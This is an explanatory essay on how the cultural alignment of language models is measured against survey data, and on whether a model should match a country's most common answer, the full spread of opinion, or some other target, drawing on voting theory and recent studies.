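# What a culturally aligned language model should match: the majority answer, the spread of opinion, or the nation

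## How cultural alignment is measured, and the choices inside the measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering questions. People ask them some questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether divorce is justifiable, whether strangers deserve trust, and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. People disagree on these questions both between countries and within them. Researchers call a model culturally aligned with a group, usually the residents of a country, when its answers to such questions resemble the group's.

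If most people in a country hold one view and a sizeable minority holds another, a model could resemble the country by giving the majority's view every time or by dividing its answers in the same proportions as the population. It is also not obvious that a country is the right group to match. The target is what a researcher compares the model's answers with, and the reference population is the people whose answers supply the target.

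### Where the human answers come from

Researchers who test models seldom interview anyone. They borrow answers from surveys that social scientists have already run, and two programmes matter most.

The World Values Survey began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and has since covered more than 120 societies. Most studies of language models use its seventh round, or wave, for which national teams interviewed people between 2017 and 2022, mainly face to face. The rules require an effective sample of 1,200 adults in most countries, 1,000 in small ones and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones such as China or Brazil. Wave 8 started in January 2024 and is planned to cover over 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). A model tested against wave 7 in 2026 is compared with answers that are four to nine years old.

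The other programme is the Global Attitudes survey of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew usually interviews at least 1,000 adults living outside institutions in each country, according to its *International Surveys*. The spring 2026 round reached about 42,000 people in 36 countries, according to The Wire's *The world has lost faith in Trump India remains uncertain*.

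Both programmes rely heavily on multiple choice, which is much of their appeal. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed options let a researcher calculate the share of people who chose each answer and compare it directly with the model's share.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the current work builds on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) created at Anthropic and described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. Pew's large share shows in the subject matter. When the team had a model sort the questions by topic, most fell under politics and policy or under regions and countries. One question is whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's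 own country. A score on such questions measures agreement about current affairs at least as much as it measures what an anthropologist would call culture.

The procedure is short. The researchers list the options with letters, end the prompt with "my answer would be (", and read off the probability that the model gives to each letter. For each country *c*, question *q* and option *o*, they divide the number of respondents who chose the option by the number who answered the question:

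P_c(o | q) = n(o, c, q) / n(c, q)

They then compute how similar the model's shares P_m are to the country's, on a scale where 1 means identical, and average over all *n* questions:

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ_q Sim(P_m(q), P_c(q))

Durmus and colleagues describe this as averaging human answers within a country. In the released data, each country's entry is a list of percentages, one per option, according to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023). This keeps all the minority answers, though the word "averaging" could suggest a single answer per country.

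The team put the questions to one of Anthropic's own models in three ways. Default prompting used the survey's wording unchanged. Cross-national prompting, generally called country prompting, added the line "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" for six countries. Linguistic prompting asked the question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country.

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, such as whether democracy or a strong economy matters more, its answers were far more one-sided than those of any public compared. Country prompting moved the answers towards those of the named country but sometimes overshot, as with Russian views on sex between unmarried adults. Translating the questions did not make the model answer like speakers of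 the language. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

That last result has not held up as a general rule. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested newer models, up to GPT-5, and found that switching to the local language raised the score in over 82% of 240 cases. For instance, GPT-4's match with China rose from 0.815 in English to 0.853 in Chinese. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Durmus and colleagues tested whether the model became *most* similar to the speakers of the language, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it became more similar than before, which is an easier test to pass.

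Country prompting is still standard. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 101 World Values Survey questions, in 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses six prompts per model and bases its design on the 2023 work.

Durmus and colleagues called the country average a simplifying assumption and wrote that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". The percentages in their data record this dissent, but in 2023 there was no account of what a model should do with it. The team said that it was measuring whether models over- or under-represent certain views, not prescribing how they should reflect human values.

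Every cultural alignment score depends on three choices: whose answers count, how to summarise them, and what the model should do with the result. Two papers can both report a model's "alignment with Japan" after making all three choices differently.

### Whose answers count

In practice, "the country" means the people who are eligible for the survey and whom fieldworkers can reach. The World Values Survey defines its population as adults who have lived in the territory, in private households, for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, but national teams apply this definition unevenly. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* reports that the team there counted migrants and temporary residents but left out prisons, military settlements and hospitals. In New Zealand, according to the Association's *World Values Survey Wave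 7 in New Zeland*, the team drew names from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents and so excludes the temporary workers who could be counted in Russia.

Other gaps come from geography and language. The Canadian sample of 1,024 adults that Pew Research Center (2025) describes excludes Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut. Including them would barely change Canada's percentages because so few people live there, but a model's score for "Canada" doesn't cover the Inuit, who make up most of Nunavut's population. World Values Survey teams must translate the questionnaire into any language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language.

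Another choice is how to weight the answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew interviews extra Muslim, Jewish and Asian adults for its American sample, then weights their answers down to match each group's share of the population. This is the correct way to estimate what Americans as a whole think, but it also makes each group's influence on the target proportional to its size. A model developer who uses the data inherits that decision about whose answers count.

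Several words run together in this literature, and they name different things:

- A country, in these datasets, is any territory that a survey lists under its own name.
- A state is a political organisation that governs a territory and the people in it.
- A nation is a large group of people who regard themselves as one people, usually with a common history and often with a claim to govern themselves.
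- An ethnic group is a set of people who share, or believe they share, a common descent, and often a language or customs too.
- A culture is a body of beliefs, habits and rules that people learn from one another and hold in common; it can belong to a village or to half a continent.

The survey's own list shows how loosely countries and cultures match. Wave 7 has separate entries for Hong Kong and Macao, which belong to China, for Puerto Rico, which belongs to the United States, and for Great Britain and Northern Ireland, which are parts of one state. Using country of residence or nationality as a stand-in for culture, or "nation as proxy" for short, is convenient, and the data format encourages it. *Carefully Considering Culture* partly tests this practice by sorting ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups, but the sorting relies on an index of ethnic diversity, which is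 also a stand-in for culture.

### How to summarise them

In an invented country, a survey question has three answers, ordered from A to C. Of the respondents, 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C.

| Summary | Meaning | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, or modal answer | The answer that more people choose than any other | A |
| Majority answer | An answer that over half choose, if there is one | A |
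| Median | The answer of the middle person, with everyone lined up from A to C | A |
| Mean | The average, after numbering A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3 | 1.5 |
| Response distribution | The share of people who choose each answer | 60%, 30%, 10% |

The mode, majority and median agree here, but they can differ. If 15 points moved from A to C, the country would split 45/30/25. A would still be the mode but no longer a majority answer, the median would be B, and the mean would rise to 1.8.

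The mean can fall on an answer that the questionnaire did not offer. If A, B and C are scored 1, 2 and 3, a mean of 1.5 lies halfway between A and B. A country split evenly between A and B has this mean, and so does one where 75% choose A and 25% choose C. If the options have no order, as with three political parties, neither the mean nor the median makes sense.

The distribution is the only one from which a reader can work out all the others. But it is a marginal distribution, meaning it covers one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether the 30% who chose B are the same people who dissent on the next question.

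Published studies differ in whether and how they summarise people's answers. GlobalOpinionQA keeps the distribution. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) follows a widely used method that takes each country's mean on ten questions and converts the ten means into a position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) scores alignment against individual respondents, 80 in each of 14 countries. It gives the model a persona with a respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, then compares the model's answer with that respondent's.

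Researchers have to summarise the model's answers too, and how they do it matters about as much. They can read the probabilities of the answer letters, take the single likeliest reply, draw many replies at random, or have the model write out percentages, as Liu and colleagues did. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 earlier studies that differ on nearly all of these choices. He also compared a model from the French company Mistral with American respondents in two ways, keeping the questions and respondents the same and letting the model reason before each answer. With many random replies, the gap between the model and the Americans was 0.022, about the same as the gap between one Western country and another. With only the likeliest reply, it was 0.188, well over twice the gap between Germany and Iran, which was the widest among the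 six countries he used.

Wording adds more noise. Nguyen and Ahmad put ten questions to a dozen models, varying the phrasing and tone and repeating runs. In 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs, the resulting variation was larger than the differences between models. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between actual countries. Their measure is arguably harsh because it divides noise by the spread among the models, so models that agree with each other will look noisy even if they all sit far from a given country. Still, all ten models they could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map. The broad finding of a Western lean therefore seems safe, but the results are probably too noisy to support a claim that some model is nearer to Sweden than to Denmark.

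### What the model should do with the result

Even if the measurement were perfect and everyone accepted 60/30/10 as the true split of opinion in the invented country, that would not determine what an aligned model does when a user there asks it the question. It might answer A, because most people there would. It might answer A six times in ten, B three times and C once. Or it might only tell the user how opinion divides.

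Not all researchers settle this question, and those who do tend to base their answer on the model's intended use. Zhang and colleagues define cultural alignment as how faithfully a model reproduces the values of the population it represents, which suits their focus on models that stand in for survey respondents. Liu and colleagues note that no model can match every country at once, and suggest the average of all human answers worldwide as the ideal. That average could be a poor target for the invented country, whose 60/30/10 split might be very different from the world's.

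Country prompting does not resolve the matter either, because "How would someone from X respond?" is a question about one person. Suppose 60% of the country answers A, 30% B and 10% C. A model that takes the question as a request for a best guess should say A. A model that gives the answers those same probabilities correctly gets a perfect score under the GlobalOpinionQA method, but if the developer sets the chatbot to print its most likely answer, every user will read A and none will see the views of the other 40%.

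## The country's most common answer as the target

A chatbot may give only a country's most common answer because of a setting, but a developer can also aim for that answer on purpose. For a country *c* and a question *q*, the modal target is the option *o* that the largest share of respondents chose:

target(c, q) = argmax_o P_c(o | q)

A model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the country's most common one. In the invented country, the percentages choosing B and C don't affect the score as long as both stay below A's. If two options tie for first place, the target is undefined.

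### The average person is someone else

Many researchers ask a model to play an "average" person, which sounds like a request for the most common answer. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models and told each to answer as "an average human being born in [country/territory] and living in [country/territory]". They also tried nine rewordings, such as "typical person" and "individual", and averaged the results. But in everyday English "average" can mean the mode, the median or the mean, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

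Tao and colleagues placed countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map using principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated answers into a few scores. Each respondent gets two scores, and a country's position is the mean of its respondents' positions. The two scores capture 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out most of it. The researchers set the model to return its most likely reply every time, so they were comparing a single choice per question with a mean across respondents.

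A model could give a country's most common answer to all ten questions and still land some way from the country's point. One of the questions asks whether most people can be trusted, and it has two possible answers. If 60% of a country says yes, a model that gives the most common answer also answers yes, which on this question puts it where a country would be if everyone said yes.

Naming the country in the prompt had mixed results. Without a country named, GPT-4o's answers lay 0.20 units from Finland's position on the map and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming Jordan cut the distance to Jordan to 0.36, but naming Finland raised the distance to Finland to 2.43. Over all 107 countries and territories, naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and helped in 71% of cases, though newer tests have found much smaller gains. Tao and colleagues take the Finnish result to mean that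 the model reflects local values poorly when the prompt names some European countries. The model may have exaggerated what Finns are like, or it may have given one-sided answers to questions on which Finns are divided, and the distance alone isn't enough to determine which.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 20 countries with the instruction "Your role is an average person from {country}". The questionnaire, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, turns 24 questions into six national scores. The models' scores for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of the scales. India looked like the best-matched country, but only because it lies close to the international average. To correct for this, the team divided each country's distance from the average by the model's distance from the country. If they computed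 the ratio as their formula states, a model that ignored the country and always returned the international average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so for most countries the international average was a better guide than the models' "average person".

### Stereotypes and the Russian example

A stereotype is a fixed belief about what the members of a group are like, whereas the modal answer is the one they gave most often. The two can agree, but a well-known result from 2023 shows that they can also differ widely.

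Durmus and colleagues gave Anthropic's model a Pew question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, or whether it depends on the situation. When the prompt named no country, the model put 67.3% of its probability on "depends" and 0.8% on "unacceptable". When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, "unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "acceptable" got 0.5%. About 31% of actual Russians had said "unacceptable", roughly the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% had said "acceptable".

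"Acceptable" was the most common answer in Russia, since all the remaining options together had about 27%. The model therefore missed both the most common answer and the spread of opinion. Its written explanation cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality, and concluded that "most Russians" would object. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little material about particular countries and had picked up superficial associations instead. A later Russian survey, reported by Window on Eurasia (2021), agrees with Pew's, with 55% finding sex between unmarried people acceptable. Among Russians over 55, 47% said it was not acceptable and 44% said it was, so the model's answer may have been slightly more common than "acceptable" in that age group.

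The model is long out of date, so its error is little evidence of what current systems have learned. The error is still a useful warning about how to read scores, especially alongside two Turkish examples from the same work. When asked how someone from Turkey would judge the claim that most people are better off in a free market, the model chose "mostly disagree", citing surveys it had supposedly seen. Most Turkish respondents had agreed. When asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, the model answered that most Turks would say yes, partly because they were, it claimed, deferential to authority. In the survey, 57% of Turkish respondents had said yes. The model reasoned from national character in both cases but matched the most common answer in only one. A match therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a country's opinions. Testing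 that requires questions on which the national stereotype is wrong.

A defender of using the most common answer as the target can fairly reply that a model's failure to match that answer doesn't show it is the wrong target. The case for the target has to rest on other grounds.

### The case for the most common answer

The argument for this target starts from the fact that a short reply has room for only one answer. An email assistant writing to a Japanese client has to choose one greeting, a voice assistant may have to answer yes or no, and a phone keyboard has to suggest the next word. The premise is much weaker for a chatbot, which has room to give the common answer and then mention that many people disagree.

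If the model must give one answer, the modal answer agrees with more people than any other. Suppose the user is a random member of the population. The chance that a given reply matches the user's own view is simply the share of people who hold that view, so the mode has the best chance. In the 60/30/10 country, a model that always says A agrees with 60% of users. A model that varies its replies in proportion to opinion agrees with a user only when both happen to land on the same option:

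0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

That is 46%. The proportional model can never do better than the modal one, because the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed the largest share.

Giving the most common answer also makes a model predictable. Neighbours who ask the same question get the same reply, as does one person who asks twice. A user who knows the assistant gives the common local view can take that into account. A tester can check the reply against a published table, whereas testing a model that varies its answers requires asking the same question many times.

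These premises support the target best where nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested models on etiquette with a dataset called NormAd. In one scenario, Sarah starts eating with her left hand at dinner in a friend's home, and the model must say whether this was socially acceptable. The prompt may say only that the dinner takes place in India, add that people there respect hygiene in dining, or state that people avoid eating with the left hand. The first version is the hardest because the model has to know the custom already. A traveller who asks this question wants to know the custom, so a model that sometimes said the left hand was fine, in proportion to the few people who might say so, would be no use. The argument is stronger for facts about a culture. CulturalBench, another dataset in the same study, asks which Hindu god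 people worship in the form of a monkey. The answer is Hanuman, and even if 5% of Indians gave a different answer, a model would have no reason to do the same 5% of the time.

Some moral opinions are almost as uniform. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which covers 25 countries surveyed in spring 2025, 92% of Indonesians and 92% of Turks call an affair by a married person morally unacceptable. In Pew's *What's morally acceptable?*, which reports an earlier survey of 40 countries, 94% of Pakistanis call alcohol use morally unacceptable, and as many say the same of sex between unmarried adults. On the question about affairs in Indonesia, a model that always gives the most common answer agrees with 92% of people, while one that gives each answer as often as people do agrees with about 85% on average. Unlike these opinions, table manners are rules that people expect one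 another to follow whatever they privately think.

In the 2025 survey, 96% of Nigerians called homosexuality morally unacceptable. The three premises support giving that answer to someone who asks what Nigerians think. Even with a majority this large, they don't show that the answer is correct or that an assistant in Nigeria should adopt it as its own view.

### When the winner has only a third of the votes

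The Pew Research Center figures on gambling are much closer. In France, 34% say it is not a moral issue, 33% call it acceptable and 32% unacceptable. With 1,006 respondents, the sampling error on the gap between two such answers is about five points, so another survey taken the same week could have put any of the three first. A model that gives the top French answer would be matching a ranking that may be due to chance. In Hungary, "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" tie at 33%.

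A clearer lead doesn't always help, because the winner may depend on how the questionnaire divides up opinion:

| Question and country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Do not condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, UK | 34% | 35% | 29% | 62% |
| Abortion, US | 21% | 47% | 31% | 52% |
| Homosexuality, US | 23% | 39% | 37% | 60% |

The last column is Pew's own total for the people who chose either "acceptable" or "not a moral issue". In all three rows, the most common answer is the condemning one (the American questionnaire says "morally wrong"), but most people do not condemn the behaviour. They are divided between the other two answers. A model that gave the most common answers would make Americans sound censorious, yet Pew Research Center (2026) finds that the US is in the middle of the 25 countries on most of the nine behaviours it asked about.

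Merging the two permissive options would fix this, but someone has to decide which options belong together. In Britain, three different groupings each produce a majority: 62% do not condemn gambling, 64% do not call it acceptable, and 69% think it is a moral matter, whether they accept or condemn it. This is a general feature of questions with more than two options, since according to *Complexities of Majority Voting*, there must be a single majority and a single minority only when people face one question with two sides.

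The best reply comes from voting theory. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group decides between two options, simple majority rule is the only procedure that meets four conditions of fairness. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extend the result to any number of options, provided that each person names just one. The conditions become:

- The procedure accepts any possible pattern of votes.
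- It makes no difference who casts which vote.
- No option has a built-in advantage.
- If an option is winning or tied and some voters switch to it while nobody else changes, it becomes the sole winner.

Only plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, meets all four conditions. A multiple-choice survey is this kind of ballot. Pew did not ask the British for their second choice on gambling, so a developer who has only the counts and accepts the four conditions must pick "unacceptable". Although 65% of people chose something else, every other option had even less support.

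Goodin and List call this a conditional defence. They do not recommend asking people for only one choice, and they show that if people could mark every option they approve of, the same reasoning would favour approval voting instead. They also exclude decisions in which there is good reason to treat the options unequally, as in some jury trials. The theorem would therefore not apply to a chatbot whose developer thinks that wrongly telling users their conduct is immoral does more harm than wrongly telling them it is fine. Counting votes also ignores what the options mean. In the Pew questionnaire, "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" are separate options, but both imply that the conduct is not immoral.

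The theorem also assumes that the group must reach a decision. An election has to produce a winner even if the leading candidate gets only 34% of the vote. A model asked what the French think of gambling doesn't have to choose one answer, unless its reply can't be longer than a word or two.

### When a country splits between two extremes

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable certain acts are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If 52% of a country answered 10 and 48% answered 1, the mean would be a moderate 5.68, but nobody there would hold a view close to it. Israel is fairly evenly split on homosexuality in the Pew data, with 47% calling it unacceptable and 46% either accepting it or seeing no moral issue, though those answers aren't on a ten-point scale.

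This case is a stronger objection to matching the average person than to matching the mode, because the modal answer, 10, is at least a view that people hold. The case also shows a weakness in the cultural map, where a country of moderates and a country of two hostile camps can have the same position.

The mode also has problems here. If 4% of people switched from 10 to 1, the mean would fall only from 5.68 to 5.32, but the mode would change from 10 to 1. For the 48% who chose 1, a model that answers 10 is as far as possible from their answer. An answer of 5 or 6 would match nobody's view but would be within five points of everyone's.

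Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad different misses are. Under the agreement argument, every miss is equally bad, so 9 is no better than 1 when the user's own answer is 10. That seems right for a user who wants to know what the next stranger will say, because an extreme guess is correct about half the time and a middling one never is. A speechwriter with both camps in the audience might reasonably want the middle answer because few people will hate it, but would be wrong to treat it as what the country believes.

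### When nobody holds all the popular answers

So far each question has stood alone. A chatbot answers many questions, often in the same conversation, and its answers add up to an outlook. Suppose a country consists of three equal groups, and a pollster asks about the coming year's budget:

| | Leave taxes alone? | Leave spending alone? | Shrink the deficit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | No |
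| Second group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most common answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" wins every question with two thirds of the votes, yet nobody answers yes to all three. In this example, the three answers contradict each other because, setting economic growth aside, a government can't shrink its deficit without changing taxes or spending. A model that gives the most common answer to each question therefore describes an unworkable budget, even though each group's own answers are workable.

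Legal theorists found this problem in courts. List describes three judges who all accept that a conclusion R, for example that a defendant is liable, holds if and only if two propositions, P and Q, are both true. The first judge accepts P and Q and therefore R. The second accepts only P and the third only Q, so both reject R. Most of the judges therefore accept P, most accept Q and most reject R, although all three agree that P and Q together imply R. If the third question is whether to reject R, the judges answer yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, the same pattern as in the budget table.

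The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that any group trying to form consistent judgements can run into this problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he asks whether the members should vote on the conclusion directly, or vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) quotes, he says that a vote on the conclusion sacrifices "collective rationality" and a vote on the premises sacrifices "responsiveness to individuals". List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, generalises the point to show that, for all but the simplest problems, a procedure can do at most two of three things: cope with every pattern of opinion, follow the majority on each question, and keep the results consistent. A model that gives the modal answer to each question therefore can't guarantee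 that its answers will be consistent.

A model could instead adopt the most common *combination* of answers. In the budget example, three combinations tie. The method is impractical with real surveys because 20 yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations, while a typical sample has about 1,000 people, most of whom may have a set of answers that nobody else shares. It would be more practical to choose some questions as premises, give the most common answer to each and derive the rest. A model that took taxes and spending as its premises would conclude that the deficit should not shrink, which two thirds of the country reject. If it started from taxes and the deficit, it would have to support cutting spending, which two thirds also reject. The developer's choice of premises would therefore determine which majority the model contradicts.

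A good reply in defence of the plain modal target is that people agree with yes-yes-yes more than with any other combination, even though nobody holds it. Every person in the country agrees with it on two questions out of three. If the model took the first group's outlook instead, that group would agree with it on all three questions and the other two groups on only one each, for an average of 1.67. This is a real advantage for users who ask one unconnected question at a time, but a much smaller one for someone who asks all three budget questions and tries to act on the replies.

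A related result, from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), weakens even the claim about agreement. A review of *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) explains that a group can settle every proposal by majority vote and still have a majority of voters who disagree with most of the outcomes. In an example from Plus magazine, five people vote on whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. Ali, Carla and Bob vote yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, like the three budget groups, and the other two people vote no to everything. "No" now wins each question by three to two, and Ali, Bob and Carla, who are a majority of the five, are each on the losing side twice.

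This time, no-no-no is a consistent set of answers. Two of the five people believe it, and it is the most common combination as well as the most common answer to each question. A model that gave it would still disagree with each of the other three people on two of the three questions. The agreement argument holds only for the total, since nine of the 15 individual votes are "no", but six of those nine come from the two people the model matches on every question.

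Anscombe's paradox cannot happen if the winning answers have an average support of at least three quarters (Wagner, 1983, *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*). The paradox requires more than half of the people to disagree with the winning answer on more than half of the questions, which means that more than a quarter of all the individual answers go against the winners.

On five Pew questions, about affairs, homosexuality, abortion, gambling and contraceptives, the most common answers in Indonesia have 92%, 93%, 93%, 89% and 44% support. The average is 82%, which is high enough to guarantee that a model giving all five answers would not disagree with most Indonesians on three or more of them. In the United States the figures are 90%, 39%, 47%, 50% and 51%, and the average of 55% is too low for that guarantee. Pew's published percentages cover each question separately, so it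 is impossible to tell from them whether most Americans would in fact disagree with such a model on three or more questions.

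## The spread of opinion as the target

Instead of picking a winner, a developer can aim for the whole response distribution. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give any particular response as the reference population is. For a model *M*, a population *G* and a prompt *x*:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every response *y*

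The same work defines two other kinds of pluralism. In Overton pluralism, the model presents all reasonable answers in one response. In steerable pluralism, it faithfully takes a stated perspective when asked.

### Three ways to reproduce a spread

A user sees replies rather than probabilities, and a model's replies could reproduce the invented country's spread of opinion in three ways:

- With a random draw, the model gives one answer per conversation and varies it between conversations in the right proportions. If 1,000 people ask the question, about 600 read A, 300 read B and 100 read C.
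- With stated percentages, the model tells every user that 60% of people say A, 30% say B and 10% say C.
- With a simulated panel, the model answers as many imagined people, and their answers split 60/30/10.

The formal definition most literally describes a model that answers as a randomly chosen person from the country would. A model that replies "60% of people here say A" may be accurate, but it doesn't meet the definition, because hardly anyone in the country would answer the question that way.

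Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, define cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces the distribution of a population's values. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The prompts named no country, so the only cue to the culture was the language of the prompt (Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese). As their language skills improved, Google's Gemma models matched human opinion better in all four languages, but OpenAI's models showed no such gain outside English.

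Their score is a rank correlation, so it measures only whether a model puts topics in the right order of popularity. If 55%, 60% and 65% of Danes favoured three policies and the imagined panels gave 10%, 50% and 90%, the score for those three would be perfect. Researchers can therefore define alignment as reproducing a distribution and still use a test that a model could pass with the wrong percentages.

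### What the most common answer throws away

The modal answer leaves out how much people disagree, which is also a fact about a culture. If one country splits 51/49 on a question and another splits 95/5 in the same direction, the modal answer is the same in both. But a newcomer who voices the minority view will find that about half the people agree in the first country and almost nobody does in the second. Abortion may be a real case. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that some Danes oppose it, but that it is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States.

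Sorensen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. The method fits the model to an average preference and so treats differences between raters as noise, but Sorensen and colleagues regard those differences as information. They also argue that AI systems should support the diversity of human values because many societies prize it. This argument is stronger when more people use the same model. A person who asks around in the invented country hears A from some neighbours and B or C from others, but if everyone asks the same chatbot and it always gives A, those conversations no longer include the other views.

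The case for matching the spread of opinion is strongest when someone wants the model to stand in for a population. A researcher who tests a draft questionnaire on a model needs to know roughly how many people will choose each option, and a model that always picks the same option is useless for this.

For an ordinary user, though, the argument supports stating the percentages much better than it supports giving one answer drawn at random in those proportions. A user who reads "60% say A, 30% say B and 10% say C" learns how the country divides. If the model draws at random and replies only "B", the user learns less than from a model known to give the most common answer, because B might be the view of nearly everyone or of almost no one. The disagreement shows up only across many conversations, which only the developer can see.

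### What a random draw costs the user

A random draw also agrees with fewer people: 46% in the invented country, against 60% for the modal answer. Breaking these averages down by the user's own view shows who gains and who loses:

| User's own view | Share of residents | Random draw agrees | Modal answer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0% |
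| All residents | 100% | 46% | 60% |

The 46% is also the chance that two randomly chosen residents agree, so the model agrees with a user about as often as another randomly chosen resident would. Residents who hold B or C hear their own view a quarter of the time on average, while those who hold A hear theirs 60% of the time. If the model always gave the majority answer, the first group would never hear their view and the second always would. Which is better depends on how much weight a minority should receive, and the agreement rates can't determine that.

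A user who asks twice, in separate conversations, has a 54% chance of getting two different answers. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unwelcome when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A developer could sample one answer for each user and keep giving it, but then one user in ten would always get C, with no sign that it is a minority view.

They also concede that a model of this kind voices harmful opinions in proportion to their support. How much this counts against matching the spread rather than the most common answer depends on how popular the harmful opinion is. In the Pew figures, "morally wrong" is the most common American answer on homosexuality, at only 39%. A model that draws its answers at random from the spread would condemn homosexuality in 39% of conversations, while one that gives the most common answer would condemn it in all of them. Random draws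 do worse with fringe views. If 2% of a country thinks some group deserves violence, a model that gives the most common answer would never say so, but one that draws at random would say so in about 20,000 of a million conversations.

As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers. If a developer in the invented country rules out C, the model gives A 67% of the time and B 33%. The result may well be a better chatbot, but it no longer matches the population, and the developer has had to judge which answers are acceptable.

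Matching the spread of opinion also requires choosing a population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general system like ChatGPT should match and leave the question open. The choice can matter a lot. Asked in surveys whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy, according to Durmus and colleagues. Counting the three countries equally gives a target of about 58%, which isn't close to any country's figure, and weighting them by population would move it towards the American one. Most of what people type into a chatbot has no such target, because nobody has surveyed a population on it.

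### How close models come

The answers of the model Anthropic tested in 2023 did not come close to matching those of any of these populations. Without a country in the prompt, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. If most other Americans chose democracy, the model matched the most common American answer but left out the two in five Americans who chose a strong economy. For Russia, it missed the most common answer as well as the spread. Durmus and colleagues note that training on human feedback tends to make models spread their probabilities less evenly over the options.

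That result is now dated, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, from July 2026, covers four much newer models. For each of the 101 survey questions in each of 13 pairings of language and country, or "slices", the researchers tried four prompts in the local language. One gave only the question, one added that the user was from the country, one told the model to answer as if it were from there, and one asked how someone from there would answer.

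They measured the gap between the model's answer and the human distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked in English without naming a country, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table gives the amount by which each prompt narrowed it, with negative numbers where the gap grew:

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
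|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. For GPT-5.4, it cut the gap between the model's answers and the country's from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The model's answers moved by 0.261 on the same scale, so most of the movement brought them no closer to the country's. Gemini gained slightly more, but it gave usable answers in only 79% of cases, and the score excludes the rest.

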